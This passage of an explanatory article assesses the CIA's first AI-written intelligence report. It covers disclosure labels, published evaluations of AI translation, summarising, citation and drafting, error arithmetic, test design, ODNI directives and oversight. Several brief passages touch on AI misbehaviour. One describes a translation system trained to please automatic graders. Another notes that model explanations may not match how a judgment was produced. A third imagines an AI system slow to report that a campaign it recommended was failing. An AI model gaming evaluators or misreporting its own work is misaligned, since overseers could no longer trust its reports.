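Whitworth said the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine did the exploitation (finding out what is in the image) or the dissemination (sending out the result). Software fills in the label for each product. The agency would not release a picture of the label or its full text, so outsiders can't see how much it explains.

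Whitworth suggested that his agency was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* stated this as fact, as others did with Ellis's remarks. Whitworth also said that humans need to double-check results for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, among other things. Presumably the products that no human touches go out where a mistake would do less harm, or before a person has had time to look, but he did not explain how the agency decides.

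These products came out of almost a decade of work. The Pentagon set up a task force in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video and other imagery, because it had far more footage than its staff could watch. The resulting project, Maven, was in operational use by early 2018, and the geospatial agency now runs the part that analyses images.

Imagery is also much easier for a machine to analyze than the politics of a foreign government. A typical detection program draws a box around an object, gives it a label from a fixed list and attaches a score, for example "transport aircraft, 0.94". An analyst can check the box against the picture. Developers can test the program on thousands of images in which people have already marked every aircraft, and count the ones it missed. The program can confuse an airliner with a bomber, or mistake an inflatable decoy for a real aircraft, but it can't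 produce a false claim about a pilot's motives, because it can only choose labels from its list.

Written analysis has no fixed list of possible answers. An analyst can write "six bombers are on the runway" from a picture alone, but to write "the government is preparing to attack", the analyst needs other evidence, a view of what the government wants, and some consideration of other reasons for moving the bombers. Two good analysts can read the same files and disagree about whether an attack is coming, and nobody can label thousands of such examples with the correct answer in advance. It may be hard to tell who was right even afterwards, because if no attack comes, the analyst who predicted one may have been wrong or the government may have changed its mind.

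How new the CIA's report was therefore depends on what kind of report it was. A machine-written raw report that restated a document's contents would be the text version of the box around the aircraft, although a model can make more kinds of mistakes when it writes. An assessment with key judgments would go well beyond anything Whitworth described.

Even within the CIA, "first" may mean only the first that the agency recognised. Its analysts had been using generative AI on secret networks for about a year when Ellis spoke. One of them could easily have asked a model for a draft, changed a few words and submitted it without telling anyone that a model had drafted it. No account says whether the report that Ellis announced carried a label like the geospatial agency's.

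## What experiments outside the CIA show about the same tasks

The CIA has published no test results for its AI projects or for the system that produced its first AI-written report. Researchers elsewhere have measured how well language models translate, summarise, cite sources and draft reports. Companies have since replaced most of the models in the 2025 experiments, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes such systems make than to how often current models make them.

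### Translation

The best-known public comparison of translation systems is the annual contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems, including the main commercial language models, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers mostly used recent texts, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, and picked difficult ones where they had enough to choose from. The material included news, social media posts, fiction and speech from YouTube videos. People graded about 18 systems in each of 16 language pairs. In most pairs, they marked every error as minor or major, then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

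Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in ten of those it matched or beat the professional human translation. From English into Russian, it scored 83.4, against 70.5 for the human translation. These results don't show that it is better than the best translators, because the contest's human translations aren't edited as carefully as, for example, a sworn translation for a court.

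A model can translate well into one language and badly into another. Anthropic's Claude 4 scored 86.9 for translation into Chinese but 47.8 for Icelandic, where the human translator scored 87.5. An agency that works in dozens of languages would have to test models in each one, and might use different models for different languages.

Speech was the hardest material. The best system for Estonian scored 96.8 on fiction but 71.0 on speech, probably because it worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The gap is also wider because the organisers had not picked the fiction for its difficulty. Intercepted telephone calls usually have worse audio than YouTube videos.

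Every system scored low on translation into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. The best scored 9.8 out of 100, and several often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the graders' scores hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.17. We can't tell from the scores whether the human translation was poor or the graders were unreliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found that human graders agree much less about languages with little training data.

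Automatic grading of translations can be badly wrong. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for translation into Egyptian Arabic, but human graders gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that automatic graders fail to detect this kind of error. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had also trained it to score well with automatic graders similar to those used in the ranking.

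The CIA mostly needs translation into English, but none of the 16 pairs has English as the target language. For rare languages, the results are therefore probably worse than the agency would get. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta project, found that models can often understand languages they cannot write. It reports that Meta's system raised the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to more than 400, out of roughly 7,000 in the world. A model that can't write a letter in Maasai may still get the gist of one, but the gist is not enough if a report depends on whether a shipment "will" or "may" leave on Friday.

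For many of these languages, the Bible is almost the only text available for a test. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) used Bible verses to test 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages, and the best model averaged 26.88 out of 100. That score measures how closely the wording matches one reference translation, not the share of sentences translated correctly. The test also shows little about how well the models would translate a letter about ammunition.

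Newer systems have overtaken the 2025 results in widely used languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, reports scores for systems on texts from the 2026 contest. Cohere's new model scored 83.6, while its 2025 translation model scored 70.0. On an older test set, all the systems scored within about five points of each other, so that test is now barely useful for distinguishing good systems from mediocre ones.

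However, an AI judge gave the 2026 scores, and Cohere also used an AI judge's scores as the reward in training, so some of the improvement may be like Shy-hunyuan-MT's success in Egyptian Arabic. One stage of training made the model worse at a few languages with little data, which Cohere's researchers blame on the training judge's weakness in those languages.

### Summaries and citations

A system can read a document correctly and still misreport what it contains or where a claim came from. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested for such errors in answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

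The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. The sourcing was seriously wrong in 31 percent, some of which credited a claim to the wrong outlet. Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. A different version of Gemini won the translation contest in the same year, so a model that translates well may still cite sources badly.

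The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, though the EBU warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable. They have also moved to newer models since October 2025, so their error rates may well be lower now. An analyst's tool would have the advantage of searching a chosen set of files instead of the open web, but it could still attribute a statement to the wrong file.

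A smaller test from October 2026 checked whether sources supported the claims in longer AI-written reports. *DiffResearch* (2026) describes a system that searches for sources and writes a report with citations. In a blind audit of ten reports, the sources fully supported 14 of 50 sampled claims, partly supported 10 and did not establish the other 26. The citations did better, with 41 of 76 fully backing the claim beside them, 21 partly backing it and 14 not backing it.

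The developers built this system for speed, and it may be much less careful than the best commercial ones. The sample is also small. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the model may have learned it in training, but a reader can't check it. About 82 percent of the citations gave at least some support, while 48 percent of the claims were supported, probably because many claims had no citation at all. A reviewer who only follows the citations will therefore think the report is better than it is, so she has to start from the claims and check what supports each one.

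### Forty statements at 98 percent

Even a far more accurate system will often make a mistake somewhere in a long report. Suppose, for illustration, that a report contains 40 statements and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent, so more than half of such reports would contain at least one error.

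Thorough checking helps a lot. If a reviewer compares every statement with its source and corrects 80 percent of the errors, the chance that a given statement is wrong falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. The chance that all 40 statements in the report are right is then 0.996^40, or about 85 percent.

| What the reviewer does | Chance that all 40 statements are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 percent |
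| Checks all 40 and corrects half of the errors | 67 percent |
| Checks all 40 and corrects 80 percent of the errors | 85 percent |
| Checks all 40 and corrects 95 percent of the errors | 96 percent |
| Checks only 10 and corrects 80 percent of the errors there | 52 percent |
| Checks all 40, corrects 80 percent of the errors, but spoils 1 percent of the correct statements | 57 percent |

The last row is so low because correct statements outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a reviewer who even occasionally "corrects" a statement that was right adds many errors. A reviewer with time for only ten statements should choose the ten on which the main conclusion depends. Checking them would raise the chance that all ten are right from 82 to 96 percent, though the rest of the report would be no better.

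The accuracy of single statements can't show how many reports are safe to use, because that also depends on how the errors are spread across reports. Suppose each report contains 40 statements, and 98 percent of all statements are right. If one report in 50 relies on a forged memo and gets every statement wrong, and the other reports contain no errors, then 98 percent of reports are error-free. If no report contains more than one error, only 20 percent are. In practice errors are seldom independent and tend to cluster. A system that writes Swahili instead of Maasai gets the whole document wrong, and one misread date makes every statement that depends on it wrong.

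A language model that checks another model's translation can also make the same mistake as the first. If both were trained on much the same text, the second may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way and approve the translation. It might, for example, catch 80 percent of errors overall but almost none of this kind. A linguist with the original recording would be a more independent check.

### Drafting whole reports

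The closest public experiments on drafting come from cybersecurity, where analysts write reports about hackers and their methods. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests a model on three stages of the analysts' work: deciding which articles matter, searching for more information, and drafting a report. In one part of the drafting test, the model extracts technical details, such as traces that an attack leaves behind. Human experts also grade its text on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and whether it credits its sources properly. A report can pass all these checks and still reach a bad conclusion.

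*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026), a review of the field, reports on a test with these three stages, evidently the same test. The models could produce structured drafts during triage and search, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex cases, such as working out which group was behind an attack. This fits the difference between a raw report and an assessment, since naming an attacker means weighing incomplete evidence, some of which the attacker may have planted. Newer models may already do better on the hard cases.

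The same review criticizes researchers for often treating a drafted report as if it were verified intelligence. It also found no study that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence helped people make faster or more accurate decisions. A policymaker would care more about this effect on decisions than about the quality of the prose.

Researchers outside government have trouble getting reports to test on. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) compared a language model's grades for security reports with those of veteran practitioners. It used a private collection of real reports, because no public one existed, plus ten artificial reports. No public experiment appears to have scored current models' reports against the US intelligence community's tradecraft standards.

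A US government programme called REASON should have come closest to testing the same tasks. IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence community, designed it to comment on analysts' drafts by suggesting further evidence and pointing out weak reasoning. This is very similar to one of the jobs Ellis described for the AI coworker, checking a draft against the standards. IARPA (2022) compares REASON to a grammar checker and states that it is not meant to replace analysts or write complete reports.

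REASON had a sensible test plan, in which a team separate from the developers would judge the systems. GovConWire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* describes three phases, each with several rounds of about 20 problems. Each problem consists of a question and a draft report. Twenty problems can only reveal a large effect. If a system improved 14 drafts and made six worse, that could be luck, since 20 coin tosses give at least 14 heads about 6 percent of the time. Several rounds together would be much more informative. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes a plan for nearly four years of development and says there was "no guarantee of success". No results appear to be public.

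### People working with AI

Trials of writing with AI have mostly measured speed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which professionals finished tasks such as short reports and delicate emails about 40 percent faster with AI. In another trial, law students who used GPT-4 took 22 percent less time on average for work such as drafting a complaint or a client memo. The effects on quality were mixed.

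Today's models write far better than those earlier ones did, but people don't read any faster. Suppose an officer needs three hours to write a report and one hour to check it. A model that drafts it in a minute cuts the total from four hours to about one, and a model that drafts it in a second saves only about another minute. The officer may also need longer to check a draft she didn't write, because she hasn't read the sources yet. A trial that times only the drafting doesn't measure how long the checking takes.

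A field study of financial analysts suggests that good tools can make the final judgment worse. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) compared analysts whose data supplier, FactSet, had introduced an AI platform with other analysts, before and after the change. Accuracy fell among those with the platform. Their reports had not become more repetitive, and the fall was no larger in reports released quickly, so the analysts had probably not just skipped their own review. The most plausible remaining explanation was that people can process only so much information.

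This was not a randomised trial, and predicting a company's results is different from predicting a missile test. But both kinds of analyst must turn a lot of conflicting material into one judgment. If the CIA's tools give an analyst three times as many relevant documents, as a good filter might, she may write a fuller assessment and still be wrong more often.

Results for translation are more encouraging. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) scored entries to the 2026 contest, including some that people wrote from scratch and others that people produced by editing a draft. The edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs, compared with 13.3 for those written from scratch. Software did the scoring and may simply give polished text higher scores, so human graders need to confirm the result. If it holds, the likely reason is that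 a translator can compare each sentence with the original, which a financial analyst can't do with a forecast.

None of these results shows how often a reader accepts a false statement because a machine wrote it. To measure that, researchers would give some readers a wrong suggestion and others no suggestion. If 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second made the mistake, the difference of 20 percentage points would be the effect of the suggestion. The false report about the Chinese ship shows that the danger is real, but one case can't show how common it is. The danger may also grow as models improve, because analysts who check many sources and find no mistakes have little reason to keep checking.

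### What carries over to classified work

The agency's documents differ from the ones in these experiments in several ways that affect the results. The agency may also be using an older model, so strong results from the newest model may overstate how well the CIA's tools perform, while results from early 2025 may now understate it.

Models' training data includes a good deal about public events, which helps them recognise a minister's name in a poor transcript. It doesn't help them with a secret laboratory that no newspaper has mentioned. Citation checks transfer better to secret material, because software can compare a statement with a secret memo as well as with a news article, provided the reviewer has permission to read the memo.

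The experiments mostly leave out deliberate deception. Nobody wrote the texts in the translation contest to mislead the translator, but a foreign intelligence service may plant a document for the CIA to find and believe. A system that translated, summarised and cited that document accurately would get full marks in most of these tests, even though its report would be false. The cybersecurity test comes closest to this problem because hackers try to hide who they are, and the models did poorly on attribution.

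For rare languages, the agency may have only two or three officers who can read the material, and the tool may be meant to reduce their workload. They would have to stop translating to grade its output. The Maasai result shows that grades are of little use when the graders disagree.

Assessments often have no answer key, but graders can judge whether the argument follows from the evidence and whether the draft considers other explanations. They can also record predictions that can be checked within a few months, such as whether a ship leaves port. Neither method fully measures whether the assessment was right.

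### How to test a CIA project

A good test of one project need not be very expensive. To test a hypothetical system that drafts raw reports in English from Persian documents, the agency would first write down what counts as success, such as halving the working time with no increase in serious errors. If it chose the measure afterwards, it might be tempted to pick one that favors the tool, and almost any tool does better on some measure.

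The agency then draws a random sample of documents that arrived after the model's training ended, including the bad scans and handwriting that a vendor's demonstration would naturally leave out. It adds some documents it knows are deceptive, to see whether the report keeps the warning signs.

The test needs a baseline of what officers produce without the tool. The agency randomly assigns each document to officers working alone, officers using the system, or the system alone. It records all working time, including time spent checking. If the system alone does as well as officers using it, their review adds nothing. If officers do worse with the system than without it, the tool is harmful, even if its drafts look excellent.

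Graders should have the original document but not know which group produced each report. All reports should have the same layout, because a machine's typical formatting can reveal that it was used. At least three people should grade each report and their scores should be averaged, since single graders of analytic writing are often unreliable. The agency can also insert known errors into some drafts before officers review them. The share of errors the officers catch shows how much they rely on the machine.

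Errors should be weighted by the harm they do. Suppose that 100 reports by officers contain 90 minor errors and one serious one, such as a missing "not", while 100 by the system contain 40 minor errors and three serious ones. The system makes fewer than half as many errors, 43 against 91. But if a serious error does 50 times as much harm as a minor one, the system's weighted total is 190 and the officers' is 140. The system does less harm only if a serious error is less than 25 times as bad as a minor one. The people who use the reports should set that weight before the results come in, and they should probably set a much higher one for a detail that exposes a source.

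Measuring rare errors takes large samples. If 300 reports contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. The agency would need nearly 800 reports from each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. That is feasible for a tool that handles thousands of documents a week, but not for one that a small office uses twice a month, so the agency would have to keep checking every report from the rarely used tool.

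The CIA should also keep the results of projects that fail. If it tested 300 useless tools, and each test had a 5 percent chance of wrongly declaring a success, about 15 would appear to work. If 30 of the 300 were real improvements and the tests detected 80 percent of those, the agency would have 24 real successes and 13 or 14 false ones. Someone deciding what to buy would need the full list to know to repeat the tests first, because the successful results alone would give no reason to doubt any of them.

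## The rules for intelligence analysis, and the argument over AI authorship

US intelligence agencies have had written standards for analysis since 2007, which the CIA could use to grade an AI-written assessment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, issues the standards. A 2004 law requires the office to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of political considerations, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary. The director last approved the standards in June 2023.

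ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Directive 203, applies to analytic products, so it covers finished assessments but apparently not raw reports. The CIA's first AI-written report seems somewhat more likely to have been a raw one, in which case it probably did not have to meet these standards.

### An AI draft and the nine tradecraft standards

Suppose a model has written the assessment based on the scientist's memo, with the judgment that the government will probably not test before next autumn. Directive 203 contains nine tradecraft standards, and the model would need something different for each:

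| Tradecraft standard | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | The scientist's record as a source, which is not in the memo |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The official probability terms and a sound basis for choosing one |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The passages behind each sentence |
| Analyse alternatives | General knowledge, and secret files for the less obvious explanations |
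| Be relevant to readers and address implications | Knowledge of what officials are about to decide |
| Argue clearly and logically | Only the draft |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | The agency's earlier assessments |
| Make accurate judgments | Good evidence, and someone to answer for a difficult call |
| Use visual information where it helps | Data for a map or chart |

Current models can largely meet the standards on argument, alternatives and charts. They put the main message first when asked, and they can suggest ten explanations for an idle test site in a few seconds. Separating information from judgment mostly requires labelling sentences, though some sentences mix the two. In "The laboratory lacks a component, so managers postponed the test", the memo may support both halves while the causal link between them is the model's guess.

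An ordinary program could check some of the standard's rules on uncertainty. "Likely" and "probably" must mean 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" must mean 45 to 55 percent. A writer also can't put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "We have high confidence that the government will probably not test" breaks the rules.

Choosing the right term is harder. Suppose the test will stay postponed only if the laboratory can't import the component and can't build a substitute. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the other, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. That is roughly even, but a fluent draft might well describe the delay as "likely" because each condition is likely on its own. The agency can check for this kind of error by counting how many of the judgments a system labeled "likely" came true. The same check works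 for human analysts, but a model can answer thousands of questions in a day, so its record is much quicker to build.

Other standards depend on access to information outside the document being analyzed. With only the memo, a model can't determine whether the scientist's earlier reports were right or whether he has just asked for more money. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider a source's motives, possible bias and possible deception, and the CIA restricts this information most tightly. Without the archive, a model might also present the delay as news when the agency had already reported it twice.

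The standard on accuracy tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Developers can train a model to make such judgments, and the model can supply a record of its sources, but only a person can answer for having relied on it. Someone has to defend the assessment to a sceptical official and, if the government tests its weapon in June, explain why the assessment was wrong.

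### Rules on sources and on AI

A companion rule, Directive 206, governs how analytic products cite their sources. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. Citing such a service is no substitute for reading the documents behind its answer.

On 17 January 2025, the outgoing director of national intelligence signed a directive specifically on AI, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505. The Trump administration made technical amendments to it, and the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it in July 2026. The directive makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations, and agencies must keep the system's output traceable to its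 inputs as far as practicable.

Directive 505 also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. This seems to cover raw reports as well as assessments. The CIA should therefore have told any recipients of its first AI-written report that AI had written it, unless the agency used one of the exceptions for operations, security, and protecting sources and methods.

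Another provision could make AI output harder to share. If a model might reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output is normally classified at the highest level of any of that data. If a model trained on top-secret files summarized a newspaper article, the summary could be top secret by default until an officer applied a lower marking.

Directive 505 does not apply when an agency tests a product only to decide whether to buy it and doesn't otherwise use it in operations. Some of the 300 AI projects may have been tests of this kind, so the directive may have applied to far fewer than 300. The directive's rules on risk rely on a framework that the Biden White House issued in October 2024. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, which may replace some of those rules.

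Congress also requires the director of national intelligence by law to keep AI rules for the agencies up to date, including rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. In December 2025, Congress's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* added a section on how the agencies develop and use AI. It provides for chief AI officers, encourages agencies to share systems, and requires them to track how well the systems perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). People with clearances, at least, could eventually use these records to answer many of the questions Ellis's speech left open.

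### Who can inspect the projects

The CIA is exempt from the public inventories of AI, but overseers can still inspect its work in secret. Its inspector general can audit the agency's programmes and interview its staff. The director can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The committees can hold closed hearings, request documents and restrict funding. None of these overseers appears to have published anything about the 300 projects or the AI-written report.

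ODNI reviews samples of finished analytic products against Directive 203 and prepares the findings for Congress, while each agency runs its own reviews. An analyst who thinks an AI-drafted assessment is biased or badly sourced can complain inside the CIA. If that fails, or if she doubts the CIA will keep her complaint confidential, she can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, an official who handles such complaints independently. Since December 2025, the annual report on these complaints has had to list every product involved. Congress also ordered a yearly survey on objectivity across all the intelligence agencies, and told five of them, not including the CIA, to run their own surveys as well.

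These reviewers can't tell from a well-written assessment alone whether the model ignored half the evidence. They also need the instructions, the documents that the search found, the drafts and the officer's changes. Directive 505 requires agencies to make their AI auditable and to audit it periodically, but each agency does its own audits.

Congress may soon require more of the intelligence agencies. In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill with more money for the most capable AI models and wider oversight, ExecutiveGov reported. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published in August, describes a bill that would write Directive 203 into law. The bill would also require a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence, a policy on AI agents, and reports to the committees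 on any novel use of AI before an agency deploys it. An AI-written intelligence report would probably have counted as novel in April 2026. The proposal suggests that senators did not think they were reliably getting advance notice of such uses.

### The case for moving faster

Directive 203 provides one of the best arguments for using AI. Analysis should be "informed by all relevant information available", and on many subjects no team of people can read all of it. An analyst who needs three minutes per document would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read 50,000 documents. If she reads only 500, she may miss the one document that contradicts her assessment, even if she writes every word of it herself. People who object to AI because it makes mistakes also have to consider the mistakes analysts make because they can't read everything.

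But reading more doesn't guarantee better judgment. The financial analysts who got an AI platform received more information and made less accurate forecasts. The volume of material is a stronger argument for using AI to find and translate documents than for letting the same system interpret them.

The second argument is about competition, above all with China. SCSP argues that the narrowing technological gap between the United States and its adversaries requires an "immediate, radical transformation" of American intelligence. Suppose Chinese intelligence can translate a stolen document and brief its leaders the same afternoon, while the CIA takes four days. If American officials have to respond within two days, even an excellent CIA assessment will arrive too late to be useful. Timeliness is also one of the official standards, and a slow report can do as much harm as a wrong one, which advocates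 of caution sometimes forget.

But a competitor's speed doesn't show which steps to cut, and the false report about the Chinese ship was also fast. The CIA used to need about 33 months to buy and approve a new system, so it can save a lot of time there without shortening the few hours a person spends checking a draft.

Advocates also expect AI to improve the analysts' own work. *The Analytic Edge*, a brief from the think tank CSIS, argues that automation would leave analysts with fewer tasks and more time to apply their expertise. An analyst who spends six hours a day sorting messages and two hours thinking about them could instead spend two hours sorting and six thinking. This would be a large gain if she can still think well about messages she has not sorted.

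*Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, goes further, proposing new investments and policies to change the craft of intelligence as a whole. It warns that without change the agencies may become obsolete before they notice. A software-defined radio does in code what older radios did with fixed circuits, so an update can give it new abilities. An intelligence service built on the same principle could presumably change how it searches, compares and reports as easily as it now edits a document.

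The warning about obsolescence is plausible because officials no longer have to wait for an analyst. If a deputy minister's speech appears online in the morning, an adviser can have a chatbot explain it by lunchtime. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* accepts that decision-makers have such tools, but concludes that intelligence agencies should compete on methodological rigour while others optimise for speed and scale. That seems right for assessments, because an agency that produced the same summary as the adviser's chatbot would have little to offer except secret information.

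### Invented facts and planted ones

The most familiar objection to AI authorship is that models invent facts. Citation checks catch many of them, and human analysts also misremember dates. But even at a low error rate, mistakes add up over a long report, so someone still has to check it.

Checking facts can't settle the main question of most assessments. In a 2024 article in the CIA's journal, Brown quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." Analysts work with incomplete and contradictory evidence, and someone may have wanted them to find much of it.

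AI makes it easier to produce such evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) describes how a dishonest source could give a language model his colleagues' names, his ministry's structure and his own past reports, and get back plausible stories to sell. If he ran the model on his own computer, he wouldn't have to send his questions to a company. Forging convincing photographs and documents used to require help from an intelligence service, but now almost anyone can do it. If the CIA then used its own model to write the report, AI might have composed the entire story, from the supposed secret to the president's briefing.

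Mulligan, a former CIA case officer who now works at the RAND Corporation, also imagines a country that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many AI-generated fakes. If 1,000 real calls are mixed with 10,000 fakes, a filter that removes 90 percent of the fakes and 5 percent of the real calls leaves 950 real calls and 1,000 fakes. A system that drafts reports from these calls might find 20 that agree about a missile test and treat them as 20 separate confirmations, even though one program invented them all.

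Even without knowing what anyone said, a human source inside the country could confirm, for example, that a general telephoned the laboratory on Tuesday, which would let analysts trust the recording of that call and discard the others. Mulligan concludes that human spying will become more important as fakes spread. He also expects it to remain the way to learn what leaders intend and to reach computers with no outside connection.

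Much of his case is about relative advantage. In the 1980s, gamblers with racing data and statistical models made fortunes from people who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models, so profit increasingly comes from knowing something that isn't in the data. Satellite pictures are also becoming less of an advantage, since anyone can buy good ones. If China and the United States both have excellent AI and the same public documents, their AI-written reports will be about equally good, and a well-placed human source could make the difference.

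Human sources lie too, and Mulligan admits that AI will help them do it. He suggests using AI to test sources, for instance with drones that check whether sources work where they say they do. He also mentions a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. He doubts it would work as well in the field. Even if it did, about half of the people it flagged would be honest if only 20 in 1,000 sources were lying.

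Recruiting sources will also become harder. Cameras and pattern recognition can follow a known intelligence officer everywhere and detect when he puts down a paper cup more carefully than people usually drop litter. Mulligan replies that no security service can investigate everyone who drops litter, so unsuspected officers will still be able to work. He may overestimate how many officers will go unsuspected, but his argument doesn't depend on human sources staying plentiful, since a scarce source can be worth more.

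### What analysts might forget how to do

Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that a model which suggests hypotheses takes part in the reasoning, because it influences how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. She worries that such a model may steer many analysts towards the same mainstream interpretation and replace the exchanges with mentors in which junior analysts learn to judge evidence.

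This is the strongest reply to the promise that AI will give analysts more time for judgment. An analyst who has sorted 2,000 reports about one laboratory may notice that the latest uses an unusual job title, and suspect a forgery. Her successor, who has read only the 40 reports a filter selected, may miss it. The agency might not see the damage for ten years, until the junior analysts of 2026 are reviewing other people's drafts. It would help if analysts regularly worked without the tools, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, but that would use up some of the time the tools were supposed to save.

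Pfaff's claim that AI "cannot think" is weaker. Her evidence includes language models' own answers that they cannot generate new knowledge, but such answers mostly reflect the models' training and are poor evidence either way. Her concern about mentoring doesn't depend on this claim, since a machine that could think very well might discourage junior analysts even more from learning to do the thinking themselves.

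In 2024 SCSP complained that intelligence analysts regarded AI as "just another software tool". Pfaff shares that concern and thinks treating it as one would be a serious mistake, but SCSP's main aim is faster adoption. She wants the agencies to learn how to govern AI, and her proposals include using several models, protecting dissent, and examining cases in which AI led to a wrong assessment. She would also have analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts. This is more useful than a general label, which may appear on nearly every document once every analyst has an AI coworker.

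### Political bias and the 19 retracted products

On 20 February 2026, two months before Ellis's speech, the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a body of outside advisers, had picked them out from hundreds of finished reports produced over the previous decade. An internal review led by Ellis agreed that they fell short of the official standards and were not independent of political considerations.

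The CIA released redacted versions of only three of the 19 reports, so outsiders can't judge the other 16. The three covered women's role in white extremist radicalisation (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). American political parties disagree sharply about gender, sexuality and contraception, so analysts may have brought their own politics to these subjects. A board that the president appoints may also be quicker to see bias in reports that his supporters dislike. The announcement doesn't explain how the board chose the hundreds of reports for review, or whether reviewers graded them without knowing who was president when each appeared.

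Ellis wants AI coworkers to compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, which might reduce bias. A program can apply the same questions to every draft, however senior the author, and check years of old reports in a few days. The agency could also test the program for bias by writing pairs of drafts with equally good evidence and arguments, one concluding that the president's sanctions are working and the other that they are failing. If the program flags the second kind much more often, it is biased.

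The same checker could hide bias if nobody ran such a test. Developers have to write its instructions and choose its examples of good and bad analysis. If they used the 19 retracted products as the bad examples, the program might learn to flag reports about contraception, whatever their quality. Analysts would soon notice which subjects get flagged and avoid them. Checking drafts can't reveal this bias, because the checker never receives the reports that analysts chose not to write.

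A shared model can also turn different individual biases into a common one. Suppose 25 analysts each estimate the chance of a coup, with independent errors that are typically about 10 percentage points. The average of their estimates will typically be off by only about 2 points, because many of the errors cancel out. If all 25 instead adopt one model's estimate, and it is 10 points too high, the average will also be 10 points too high, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

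Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, sees a different threat to objectivity. Grunspan and colleagues propose a human-AI system that would run collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. Russo objects that the system would also try to influence what adversaries do, which blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. A system that had recommended a campaign against a foreign minister might be slow to report that the campaign was failing. The CIA has long done both analysis and covert action, but in separate directorates, and it could keep the AI systems separate too.

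### Reasons, signatures and "key decisions"

In 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks objected to giving leaders recommendations from a process that nobody understood, Defense Daily reported. She wanted a clear link from the evidence to the conclusions. She also wanted to know what would increase her confidence in a result, because that would tell the agency what to collect next. For example, if an assessment of the nuclear test depends mainly on one imported component, officers can look for the shipping records.

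Meyerriecks was confident that developers would solve the problem, because doctors and lawyers needed the same transparency. Developers have solved part of it. A modern system can attach a source to every sentence and list the evidence that would change its conclusion. It can also keep the kind of searchable record that The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes.

Such a record shows which documents the model received and what it wrote about them, but not necessarily why its judgment relied on the scientist rather than the engineer. If an officer asks, the model will generate an explanation, but this may not describe the calculation that produced the judgment. Human analysts also give reasons they thought of afterwards, but their managers have years of experience with how people fool themselves and can send an analyst back to find new evidence.

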